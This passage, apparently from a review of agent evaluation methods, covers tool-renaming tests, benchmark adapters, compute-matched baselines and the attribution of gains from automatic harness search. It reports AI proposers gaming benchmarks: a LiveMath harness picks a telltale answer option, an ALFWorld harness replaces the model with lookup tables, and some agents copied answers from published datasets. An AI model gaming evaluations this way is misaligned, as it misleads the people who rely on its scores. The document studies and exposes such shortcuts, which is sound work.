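The next table compares ordinary supervised fine-tuning with PAFT. The first three results are percentage changes relative to a score on the unaltered tasks. For example, the ordinary model's score fell from 82.3% to 40.8% when the ticket-price tool was forbidden, a relative drop of 50.4%. The last column is the share of unsolvable tasks that the model correctly refused to answer.

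| Training steps | Method | Forbidden tool | Replacement tool | Reversed dependencies (as labeled) | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Ordinary | −67.7% | −48.2% | −39.9% | 0.3% |
| 200 | PAFT | +28.6% | +26.5% | +22.7% | 99.3% |
| 400 | Ordinary | −53.9% | −45.4% | −32.5% | 0.0% |
| 400 | PAFT | +5.6% | +4.9% | −2.8% | 97.8% |
| 600 | Ordinary | −51.3% | −46.4% | −33.0% | 0.1% |
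| 600 | PAFT | −2.5% | −2.9% | −10.7% | 99.6% |
| 800 | Ordinary | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| 800 | PAFT | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

PAFT helped at every checkpoint, but its advantage shrank as training went on. Part of the shrinkage comes from how the paper expresses the results. Judging by the positive numbers, the paper appears to compare PAFT with the ordinary model's score on unaltered tasks at the same step, which rose from 65.6% at step 200 to 82.3% at step 800. On this reading, the PAFT model's accuracy on the forbidden-tool test was about 84%, 85%, 80% and 79% at the four checkpoints. It fell by a few points after step 400, much less than the drop from +28.6% to −4.1%.

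The column for reversed dependencies seems to contain a mistake. The ordinary model's losses there are identical to those in the paper's appendix for the medical domain. For reversed dependencies, the appendix lists much larger losses of 74%, 83%, 81% and 52%. So the column probably shows that PAFT helps with a new domain, and is not good evidence that it helps with a new order of tools.

Lv and colleagues also trained on each kind of alteration alone, and each mainly fixed the problem it resembled. Training on unexpected results cut the loss on the replacement-tool test to 3.2% but left correct refusals at 1.7%. Training on fatal errors raised correct refusals to 99.2% but left a loss of 38.9% on the forbidden-tool test.

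The researchers generated the training alterations without using the specific variations in the test set, but both sets contain reworded names, fatal errors and messages about replacement tools. For a PAFT model, the altered tasks are therefore more like an in-distribution holdout than a test of unfamiliar conditions. A developer who trains on altered tools needs to hold out whole kinds of alteration, not just new examples of the same kinds.

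### Renaming tests in established benchmarks

OpenAgent's main strength is that most of its changes have a clear cause. Its main weaknesses are its synthetic tasks and its small, older model. Lv and colleagues partly addressed the synthetic tasks by replacing the distance tool with a live mapping service and retraining both models. They saw the same trends, but the questions were still the same simple lookups.

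Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, ran renaming tests in 16 existing benchmark environments. They replaced the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless symbols and kept the detailed descriptions. They also tested several models before and after supervised fine-tuning, so it is possible to compare gains. These are the scores of Gemma3-12B on the household tasks of AlfWorld:

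| Action names | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.5% | 46.0% | 23.5 points |
| Synonyms | 25.0% | 31.5% | 6.5 points |
| Symbols | 27.0% | 13.0% | −14.0 points |

Before training, the model did slightly better with the new names, so they had not made the tasks harder for it. Most of the gain depended on the old names. In one case, "go to" became "navigate to", and a trained agent kept trying "go to" despite repeated error messages.

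The same training transferred much better in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Gemma3-12B gained 70 points with the original names, 62 with synonyms and 66 with symbols. But AgentLM-70b, which was trained on a different set of examples, fell from 50.2% to 2.3% with synonyms and to zero with symbols in another version of WebShop. So good transfer in one environment, or with one training set, is weak evidence of good transfer in another.

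Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both work. They gave each action its original name and a synonym, ran the tasks with each name listed first, and averaged the counts. Their measure, Interface Reliance (IR), is

IR = exp[(1/K) Σ log((n_original + 1) / (n_synonym + 1))]

where K is the number of tasks and each n counts how often the agent used that kind of name in a task. A value of 1 means no preference. AgentLM-70b scored 9.91 on AlfWorld, a strong preference for the old names, yet it lost only 5 to 15 points there when they disappeared. On WebShop, where it collapsed, its IR was 0.93. A preference for a name is evidently different from an inability to work without it, so IR is a useful addition to a renaming test but a poor replacement for one.

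The result can also depend on when training stops. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on database tasks, its score with the original names rose early on, while its score with new names fell at first and recovered with more training. OpenAgent's supervised model followed a somewhat similar course on the forbidden-tool test, scoring 20.6% before training, 21.1% after 200 steps and 40.8% after 800. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its native score alone could pick one that depends heavily on the old tools.

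### Newer models

Frontier models are less sensitive to tool names, though estimates vary. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on tasks that need a single tool call. Renaming the tools lowered average success only from 97.9% to 93.0%. In a small follow-up with altered names and descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini solved 21 of 30 tasks. It solved all 30 when the researchers listed explicit aliases beside the altered names.

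Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Four recent strong models chose a wrong or nonexistent tool 3.9–8.6% of the time with the standard tools, and 19.6–31.4% of the time when the researchers replaced the right tool with an equivalent one that had a different name. The effect may be larger because Qi and colleagues used tools from public benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training, while Zheng and colleagues wrote their own.

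Qi and colleagues also tested whether improvements carry over. They took five published methods for reducing wrong tool calls, tuned them on the standard tools, and applied them to two small models. With Qwen-3.5-9B, the Gorilla method cut wrong choices from 19.4% to 9.1% on the standard tools but raised them from 47.5% to 53.7% on the replacements. All five methods showed this pattern on both models, which is strong evidence of overfitting to the standard tools, at least in small models.

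Tools can change in ways other than renaming, and some of these changes do not test for overfitting. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), Xu, Han and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, altered versions of 25 Toolathlon tasks. Each version changed the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tools. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 34.0% to 29.7% and Claude Opus 5 from 32.0% to 28.3%, but these averages combine all four kinds of change. Among the tool changes, making a description false hurt performance about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A false description will mislead any agent that reads it carefully, so a test for overfitting should keep descriptions accurate. In OpenAgent's forbidden-tool test, the description was accurate and only the familiar name was misleading.

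Real tools also change in several ways at once. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the release histories of 515 MCP servers and found that later versions had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools. They then had an LLM rewrite the code of 123 servers to imitate such updates. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made little difference. Simulated updates show better than a renaming test how an agent will cope with real ones, but they make it harder to trace a failure to one feature.

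A tester can change the tools in stages to narrow down why a gain doesn't carry over. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) uses three versions of AlfWorld's tools. The first has the 13 original tools. The second renames every tool and argument, so `Go` becomes `NavigateTo`. The third keeps the new naming style but merges the tools into five, each with an extra argument that selects the action. If an agent's gain survives the renaming but disappears after the merger, the old names are probably not the problem, and the tester can focus on how the agent handles actions that are grouped differently.

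## Running an agent on a benchmark it was not built for

Altering the native tools leaves the tasks familiar, so the tester also has to run both the baseline agent and the changed agent on an external benchmark. Most benchmarks have their own tools, instructions and way of connecting an agent, so running the agents on a new one takes some engineering. A mistake in that engineering can look just like a failure of the gains to transfer.

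### Freezing the agent

Before looking at the external tasks, the tester saves exact copies of both agents, including the harness code, prompts, memory contents and model settings. Tuning an agent on those tasks later would turn the external benchmark into one the agent was built for.

The model is the hardest part to keep fixed because its provider controls it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that arose in building HAL, a system for running many agents on many benchmarks. One provider replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name on the day it came out. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to several providers, could serve the same model at different numerical precisions from one call to the next. If the baseline agent runs before such a switch and the changed agent runs after it, the effect of the switch can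 look like a gain. Researchers can detect the switch from their logs only if they recorded the provider and model version for every call. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, avoided the problem by sending every request to the model's own maker and turning off fallbacks to other providers.

A frozen agent can also contain parts of the external benchmark. The official few-shot agent for τ-bench, which puts worked examples in the prompt, included tasks from the test set. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, when they used a language model to search the logs. They discarded the results. Searching the agent's prompts and memory for external tasks before the runs is cheaper.

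### Writing the adapter

An adapter is a program that connects an agent to a benchmark. It gives the agent the task and the tool schemas, passes the agent's calls to the benchmark's functions, returns the results, and delivers the final answer or state to the grader. In HAL, the agent only has to provide a function, `run(input)`, that takes a task and returns a response. The benchmark supplies the files, limits and scoring.

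A faithful adapter passes on tool descriptions, results and error messages unchanged. An adapter gives an agent an unfair advantage if it repairs malformed calls or hides irrelevant tools for that agent alone. It puts an agent at a disadvantage if it cuts off long results or drops part of a description. The logs should therefore show both what the agent sent and what the benchmark received.

The format of a tool call can greatly affect an agent's score. In the database tasks of AgentBench, an older collection of agent tests, models originally wrote their actions as plain text. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used structured tool calls instead, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 63.3%, compared with a published 36.7%. Judging from the logs, most of the improvement came from fewer parsing failures. But Llama-2-70B, which had no training in structured tool calls, fell from 21.3% to 0.6% on a card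 game in the same collection. If one agent's logs are full of parsing errors, the tester should suspect the adapter before concluding that the agent cannot do the tasks.

### Deciding which prompts may change

Some of the prompt has to change, because the agent needs to know the new task, the rules and the answer format, but adding advice on how to solve the tasks amounts to tuning. A reasonable rule is to use the benchmark's own instructions word for word and give both agents the same additions.

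The benchmark's instructions can conflict with the agent's. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells agents to return a blank answer if they cannot find the information. One harness in HAL told agents to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the explanation counted as a wrong answer. In the logs, this looks like a sensible decision to abstain, given in the wrong format. An architecture with elaborate instructions for finishing a task is more likely to have such conflicts than a simple baseline.

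Small additions can also favor one agent. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues compared four harnesses, mostly with default settings. One harness, openJiuwen, is a framework rather than a finished agent, so they built an agent from its parts. On two of the three benchmarks, they had this agent report the remaining time before each model call, an addition they do not describe for the other harnesses. On one of those two benchmarks, openJiuwen scored highest with four of the five models. The time reminder may have had little effect on those scores, but the comparison cannot rule out that it helped.

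### Keeping the grader and matching the limits

The tester should keep the benchmark's own grader, because a rewritten one could reward the habits of a particular agent. But the agent still has to leave its work where the grader can find it. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an attempt a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves something the grader can evaluate, whether or not it is correct. OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, running the model MiniMax M3, averaged 36 out of 100 on AgentSkillOS, a set of file-producing tasks. Just over a third of its attempts were valid completions, but those averaged about 95, which suggests that the agent mainly had trouble finishing and handing over its work.

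A high completion rate does not guarantee that the integration between a model and a harness works. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day office work, Kimi K2.7 completed every attempt validly in the Codex CLI harness but scored 12, compared with 70 in OpenCode, another harness.

Both agents also need the same limits on steps, tokens, time or cost, though any single limit favors some agents. A step limit favors agents that make several tool calls per step, and a time limit favors fast models. Default limits are easy to miss. In Li and colleagues' set-up, OpenHands, an open-source coding harness, capped output at 16,000 tokens by default, so they raised the cap to 128,000. The same reasoning-effort label can also mean different amounts of computation for different models. Kapoor and colleagues' software translated "high" into 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not publish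 its figure.

If one agent reaches a limit much more often than the other, the limit may be producing the difference. In UniACE, which allows 20 steps, 32.4% of GPT-5-mini's failures came from running out of steps. The tester should report actual use as well as the limits, because agents under the same limits can spend very different amounts. (Whether a gain survives against a compute-matched baseline is a separate comparison.)

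### Running both agents and reading the failures

Both agents should run the same tasks through the same adapter, preferably alternating so that outside changes affect them equally. Live websites are a particular risk. In UniACE, the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% on BFCL's web-search tasks with the live web and 59.0% with saved pages. The saved pages came from the tasks' reference sources, which probably made the tasks easier, but using saved pages does give both agents the same evidence.

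The tester also needs a rule for reruns before seeing any scores. Rerunning crashed attempts for only one agent gives it extra chances.

Many failures have little to do with the agent's ability. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three of HAL's benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some agents hit a provider's rate limit and failed silently, and the grader recorded these failures as wrong answers.

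It can be hard to tell an integration fault from a weakness of the harness. Li and colleagues describe two attempts by Kimi K3 to move text in an image, one in the harness PI and one in the harness openJiuwen. In both, the model started the image editor GIMP without telling it to quit, so the command hung. PI has no default time limit on commands, so that attempt waited until the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then found the cause, saw that the image was already there, checked it and passed. The missing time limit is part of PI's design, so it should count against PI. If the tester's adapter had supplied the command tool, the missing limit would be an integration fault, and the tester should fix it and rerun both agents.

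Repeated identical errors are another useful sign. OpenHands ends an attempt when the same action keeps failing, which happened in 55 of Li and colleagues' runs. In 48 of those runs, Kimi K3 repeated an edit request without the required content. Kimi K3 did not make this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

The tester should read successful runs as well as failed ones, for both agents. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent obtained an AssistantBench answer from a research paper or a published copy of the dataset. If the tester looks only at the changed agent's failures, the repairs will tend to raise only that agent's score.

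### The smallest adequate design

The minimum is two architectures on two benchmarks with one model, which gives four scores. From these, the tester calculates the gain on each benchmark, then the average of the two gains and their difference:

main effect of architecture = (native gain + external gain) / 2

interaction = native gain − external gain

| Invented result | Native gain | External gain | Main effect | Interaction |
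|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benefit | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gain fitted to the native benchmark | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Mostly fitted gain | 20 | 3 | 11.5 | 17 |

A new design that helps on both benchmarks produces a main effect of architecture, while a gain fitted to one benchmark produces an interaction between architecture and benchmark. The main effect alone can mislead, since it is still 10 points in the second row, where the new design has no effect on the external benchmark score.

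Repeated runs help separate an interaction from chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides variation in scores into a model effect, a harness effect, their interaction, and variation between runs of the same model and harness. The same calculation works for a transfer test if benchmarks replace models.

An interaction does not prove overfitting, however. A better memory system, for example, may help only on long tasks. Such interactions are also common. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed six models, four harnesses and four benchmarks, and found that the harness-benchmark interaction was about 3.2 times as large as the main effect of the harness. The study measured safety rather than task success, but it shows why a result on one benchmark is a poor guide to how well a harness works in general.

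### Adding models

A tester who uses only one model cannot tell whether the new architecture is better in general or merely suits that model. The results in *Finding the Right Fit* illustrate this. The table shows the change in score, in points out of 100, from replacing OpenHands with PI, a minimal harness with four tools. TUA-Bench covers general terminal use, ALE-CLI professional work, and Terminal-Bench 4 hard command-line tasks.

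| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +4.4 | +4.6 | +11.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −7.0 | −2.9 | −27.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | −9.3 | −3.9 | −9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | +8.2 | +8.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.1 | −3.5 | +3.2 |

PI does better on all three benchmarks with GPT-6 Astra and worse on all three with Claude Opus 5, so testers who each used only one of these models would reach opposite conclusions. On average across the five models, the change shifts scores on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI by less than a point. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so the smaller differences could be noise, but a 27-point loss is hard to explain as noise.

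Tuned harnesses can also depend on the model. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had language models improve other agents' harnesses. On three of the four tasks, every final harness kept only part of its gain when it ran with two models not used in the tuning.

Averages can hide these patterns. Zhang and colleagues calculated how far each pairing's rate of valid completion departed from what the averages for its model and harness would predict:

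Δ = pair's rate − model's average − harness's average + overall average

For Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI, Δ was −17.6 points on a software-repair benchmark and +14.4 on a long-context planning benchmark. Its average over all six benchmarks was +0.1, which looks like no interaction. A report should therefore give every cell as well as the averages.

It also helps to run every combination of benchmark and harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzed a leaderboard that lacked many of these combinations, and removed the remaining ones one at a time to see how the estimates changed. The estimates that changed most included the main effect of the harness and its interaction with the benchmark, both of which a transfer test needs. But running every combination on only a few tasks is not much better. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with each of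 four harnesses on 15 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task with three of the harnesses and by three tasks with the fourth, which is only weak evidence that the size of the lead depends on the harness.

### Three shared systems

Building an adapter for each agent-benchmark pair is slow, so several groups have built shared systems. These systems differ in how much of the agent they standardize.

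| System | What stays the same | What varies | Gains it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Benchmark interface, grading and logging | The whole agent | Harness or model |
| UniACE | The harness, with each benchmark's own tasks and success criteria | Mainly the model | Model |
| TAE-Bench | The harness, 27 tools, instructions and budgets | The model | Model |

HAL is the best fit for testing a new architecture because it does not change the architecture. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Specialized harnesses outscored a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench. This is only half of a transfer test, because each specialized harness ran on the benchmark it was built for and not on the other. The general harness cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so unequal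 computation may explain part of the gap.

UniACE takes the opposite approach and runs every model in one harness that contains nothing specific to a benchmark. This can test whether a gain from the model's weights persists outside the model's usual harness, but it doesn't suit a study of the harness itself, which UniACE would replace.

A common harness can also affect scores. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the published scores were 61.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In UniACE they were 28.7% and 55.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed tool calls or caused formatting errors. The older, weaker model's 27-point lead is a reason to check for integration faults. The comparison also uses published scores rather than new runs of the original harness, so the model versions may differ.

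In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) also gave every model the same tools on TAE-Bench. They used one version of OpenCode, disabled its native tools and had all 27 models work through 27 MCP tools on 191 tasks. This removes one way for an agent to bypass the benchmark's tools and makes logs easier to compare. For instance, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 strategy tasks, but averaged 26 and 62 tool calls respectively. A tight limit on calls could have made their scores very different.

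A fixed harness removes differences in what the models receive, but it can still suit some models better than others, as the results with OpenHands and PI show. Liu and colleagues' claim that with this design "the harness itself introduces no capability differences" is therefore too strong.

### One combined tool set

An adapter can offer an agent only the tools for the current benchmark, or add them to a larger collection. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using General AgentBench, a set of 496 tasks from seven benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. In the baseline condition, the agent gets the usual tools for each kind of task. In the general condition, it gets all the tools at once through MCP and has to work out which ones it needs.

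The published averages fell for all ten models, by 7.0% to 31.2% in relative terms. GPT-5 fell from 60.9 to 47.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.3 to 30.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest fall, from 48.4 to 45.0, but that fall seems to come from inconsistent averaging. Its baseline figure is a plain mean of the seven benchmarks, while its general figure gives the four domains equal weight, as the averages for most of the other models do. If both figures weight the domains equally, its average goes from 45.1 to 45.0. The other nine models still fall by about 9% or more.

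Some scores rose. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 45.0% to 56.9% on WebVoyager, a web-search benchmark. In the logs, agents sometimes found information with tools from other benchmarks, such as a function that searches for AI models on Hugging Face, so the combined tool set gave them useful options as well as distractions.

All the original functions were still available, so the drops in score are better evidence of difficulty choosing among many tools than of difficulty using unfamiliar ones. They also show that the size of the tool set can change how agents compare. When the averages are calculated consistently, GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrank from 15.8 points to 2.1. A tester should choose a tool set that matches the agent's intended use and give both agents the same one.

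### Whether to use the maker's harness

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI now make harnesses for their own models, and researchers disagree about whether to test a model in its maker's harness or a shared one. Some favor the maker's harness because the two may work best together and many customers will use them that way. *Harness-Bench* (2026) preserves each harness's native behavior for similar reasons and fixes only the tasks, conditions and scoring. Others favor a shared harness because otherwise nobody can tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the harness.

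The evidence does not show that models generally perform better in their maker's harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, but OpenHands beat it by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. OpenAI's Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on 36 AI research tasks and found that the models ranked in the same order in Claude Code, their makers' harnesses and OpenCode.

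Results on HarnessOpt-Bench are similar, though the work is more unusual. A model, called the optimizer, uses a coding harness to edit another agent's harness and is scored on how much that agent improves. Ursekar and colleagues tested five models on four tasks, for 20 model-task pairs. The harness from the model's maker and OpenCode each won ten pairs. Against mini-swe-agent, a simpler shared harness, the maker's harness won six, lost 13 and tied one. They did not equalize how much computation the optimizers used, and skill at improving harnesses may not reflect skill at ordinary tasks, so these results are only indirect evidence about other agents.

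They recommend shared harnesses for comparing models. That makes sense when the gain is in the weights, provided that the old and new models both run in the same harness, and preferably in a second one as well. When the gain is in the harness, the maker's harness may be what is being tested, and replacing it would remove the gain the test is meant to measure. A comparison of finished products can use each maker's harness, but it cannot show which part of the product improved.

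## Separating better design from shortcuts and extra computation

Running two agents on two benchmarks shows how much of a gain carries over, but not what caused it. A new harness can raise a score because its design is better, because it contains shortcuts that work on only one benchmark, or because it uses more computation, for example by attempting each task several times. These causes are especially hard to tell apart when a program wrote the harness, since no person chose the changes.

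### How automatic harness search works

Automatic harness search, also called harness evolution, starts from a baseline harness and a search set, the tasks it learns from. The agent attempts these tasks, and the search program saves the scores and the traces (full records of what the agent did). A second agent, the proposer, reads the traces, looks for the causes of failures and edits the harness. The program runs the edited harness on the same tasks, adds the new scores and traces to its records, and starts another round. At the end, it keeps the harness with the highest score.

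*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Code to propose new harnesses and let it read the code, scores and traces of every earlier one. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. Early in one run, Claude Code combined structural fixes with a rewritten prompt in two harnesses, and both scored worse than before. It identified the prompt as the likely cause, tested the fixes separately, and later switched to a safer addition, which produced the best harness of the run.

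*Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE; Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts more restrictions on the proposer, which must predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it might break. The program compares these predictions with the next round's results and undoes edits that did not work. The proposer cannot alter the grader, switch models or raise the reasoning effort. Ten rounds with GPT-5.4 raised pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

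Both teams searched for better harnesses on the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks they used for the final score, although Lin and colleagues also tried their harness on another benchmark. Lee and colleagues argue that Terminal-Bench is too small and expensive to split and that other developers tune on it too. They checked their harnesses for text copied from particular tasks. Such checks can catch crude shortcuts, but they don't correct for noise in the score the search uses to pick the winning harness.

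### Why the winning score is too high

A measured score depends partly on luck, so the highest scorer among many candidates is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it happens even if no candidate contains a shortcut.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. When a search picks the best of K candidates on fresh tasks, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

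(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The last term, κ, is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If 16 harnesses are equally good but their measured gains have a standard deviation of 3 points, h² is 0 and the winner will look about 5.3 points better than it is.

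Hu and Tang also measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classification and math problems. In a study with a plan fixed in advance, the final score on the selection tasks exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256. GEPA, an established prompt optimizer, also overstated its gains. When it started from a prompt it had already optimized and used 16 validation tasks, it reported improvements of 25 points on each of two benchmarks, but the true improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

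These were not agent tasks, but agents' results also vary between runs, which adds noise. Lin and colleagues reduced this noise by running each task at least twice, but their 7.3-point gain probably still includes some luck. A simple remedy is to score both the original and final versions on tasks the search never used. In Hu and Tang's experiments, using 64 such tasks removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

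### Compute-matched baselines

Extra computation helps on fresh tasks too, so testing whether it explains a gain requires a compute-matched baseline. This baseline is the original agent given as much inference computation as the improved agent uses. If the improved agent makes ten times as many model calls per task, the original might attempt each task ten times and return its most common answer. If the original then scores as well as the improved agent, the extra calls are enough to explain the gain.

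*Measure Then Revise* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) searched for better harnesses on 50 of τ-bench's retail tasks and tested the results on 65 others. The model, gpt-oss-120b, started at low reasoning effort. Searches that edited the prompt or added checks before database changes changed held-out accuracy by −3.0 to +0.2 points. Searches that wrote a program to set the reasoning effort at each turn did much better. The best search method raised accuracy by an average of 11.6 points, to 49.7%, and the agent produced about 1.8 times as many tokens.

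The original harness scored 48.2% when the researchers set the effort to medium throughout, which took about 1.6 times as many tokens as low effort. That score was not statistically significantly different from the held-out result of 49.7%. When the search started from medium effort, the harnesses it selected were less accurate than the one it started with. The search had mostly found an automatic way to reach a result that raising the effort setting also achieves.

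Matching the computation takes some judgment because two agents may make the same number of calls but use very different numbers of tokens. The rule for combining attempts also matters. An agent can take a majority vote by itself, but it needs an external check to pick out the one correct attempt in ten. A baseline that gets credit for any correct attempt may therefore be stronger than anything a user could run.

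The tester also has to decide whether to count the computation used to search for the harness. If the aim is to solve a fixed set of tasks once, that computation is part of the total. If the harness will be used on thousands of new tasks, the search adds little computation per task, and the computation the harness uses on each task matters more.

### Harness-Delta Attribution

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (HDA) combines a compute-matched baseline with an audit for shortcuts. Call the baseline harness H₀ and the harness found by the search H₁, and let S be a harness's score on the search set. The gain is

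ΔS = S(H₁) − S(H₀)

HDA first resamples the tasks to test whether the gain is statistically significant. If the gain could easily be noise, HDA stops without explaining it. Otherwise, an auditing agent builds two more harnesses, and a person reviews the agent's decisions on each.

The first, H_scale, is the compute-matched baseline. If H₁ uses no more computation than the original, H_scale is just H₀.

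The second, H_neutral, is the new harness with its shortcuts disabled. The auditor looks for code that bypasses the model, such as constant answers and lookup tables, and for rules that exploit how the benchmark's designers built the tasks. It disables each shortcut with the smallest possible edit.

The scores of these four harnesses divide the gain into three parts:

T = S(H_scale) − S(H₀)

O = S(H₁) − S(H_neutral)

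G = S(H_neutral) − S(H_scale)

T is test-time scaling, the gain that the original design gets from extra computation alone. O is overfitting, the score that the new harness loses without its shortcuts. G is the remainder, which includes any real improvement in design. In the sum of the three, S(H_scale) and S(H_neutral) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

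T + O + G = S(H₁) − S(H₀) = ΔS

One search used Meta-Harness to improve a harness for Qwen3.5-2B on LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. The score rose by 40.0 points, which HDA divides as follows:

| Part of the gain | Share | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting (O) | 64% | 25.6 |
| Test-time scaling (T) | 0% | 0 |
| Remainder (G) | 36% | 14.4 |

The search set had only 35 questions, so a gain of 40 points means 14 more correct answers. When the auditor disabled the shortcuts, the gain fell by nine answers to five.

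The main shortcut on LiveMath is to choose the option that says another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. Such an option appears in 21 of the 35 questions and is the right answer every time. HDA found that three search methods exploited this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that recognizes the wording and, in the harness for the smallest model, selects the option without calling the model. SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions, made the option the default answer. AHE added a rule about it to the prompt.

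### Results in 25 settings

*Harness-Delta Attribution* covers 25 combinations of search method, model and benchmark, 21 of which had significant gains. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of those gains and test-time scaling for 14%, while the other 32% came from neither. Together, overfitting and test-time scaling accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 combinations.

The overall average hides large differences between benchmarks, as these averages of the individual results show:

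| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | O | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 of 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 7 of 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 of 5 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 of 7 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 significant settings, so the 54% depends as much on the choice of benchmarks as on harness search. A study with more software tasks would probably have found much less overfitting.

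CREATE's scoring rewards long lists of good, varied answers, so extra model calls are an obvious way to raise the score. Meta-Harness wrote a harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 that calls the model 20 times per question. The compute-matched baseline recovered 49% of that harness's gain. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the baseline did better than the new harness.

On SWE-bench Verified, some of the changes look useful for any coding agent. For example, one harness warns the model when an edit command has not changed any file. But it also warns when a patch adds 12 or more lines, because successful patches in the search set tended to be short. That second rule could discourage a correct but longer fix on other tasks, and disabling it removed 23% of the gain.

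### Why held-out tasks did not expose the shortcuts

The most extreme harness was the one Meta-Harness produced for ALFWorld, where the agent used a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The code grew from 66 lines to 503, and success on the search set rose from 0% to 100%. But the finished harness never calls the model. It matches the wording of each task against fixed patterns, looks up where 47 kinds of objects are likely to be, and follows recipes for tasks such as heating things in the microwave. Because it is an ordinary program for playing ALFWorld, its score doesn't measure the model's ability. HDA attributes the whole gain to overfitting.

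This harness also solved 93.3% of 120 held-out games, which the researchers had tried to make different from those in the search set. Seventy-five belonged to three task types absent from the search set, and another 20 took place in a bedroom, a kind of room the search had not included. But every game runs in the same simulator, with the same objects, rules and phrasing, so the lookup table and recipes still worked.

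The training data of the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, may also have included ALFWorld. The code includes a recipe for cooling objects in the fridge, although none of the 50 search games was a cooling task. Holding out tasks offers little protection if the proposer was trained on the whole benchmark. Changing the simulator's object names or task wording, as in the renaming tests described earlier, would be a better check because the program depends on matching exact text.

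LiveMath's held-out questions had the same flaw as its search questions. The telltale option appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was correct every time. The harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 of the other 71. Once an audit has identified a shortcut, scoring the held-out tasks that contain it separately from those that don't is an easy way to see how much it affects the results.

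Held-out tasks were still useful outside ALFWorld. The held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 settings, and in four settings the new harness did worse than the original. The researchers also tried choosing the harness by its score on separate validation tasks. With Meta-Harness, this improved the held-out score in 10 of 16 settings and lowered it in six, so it was not a reliable safeguard.

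### How far to trust the division

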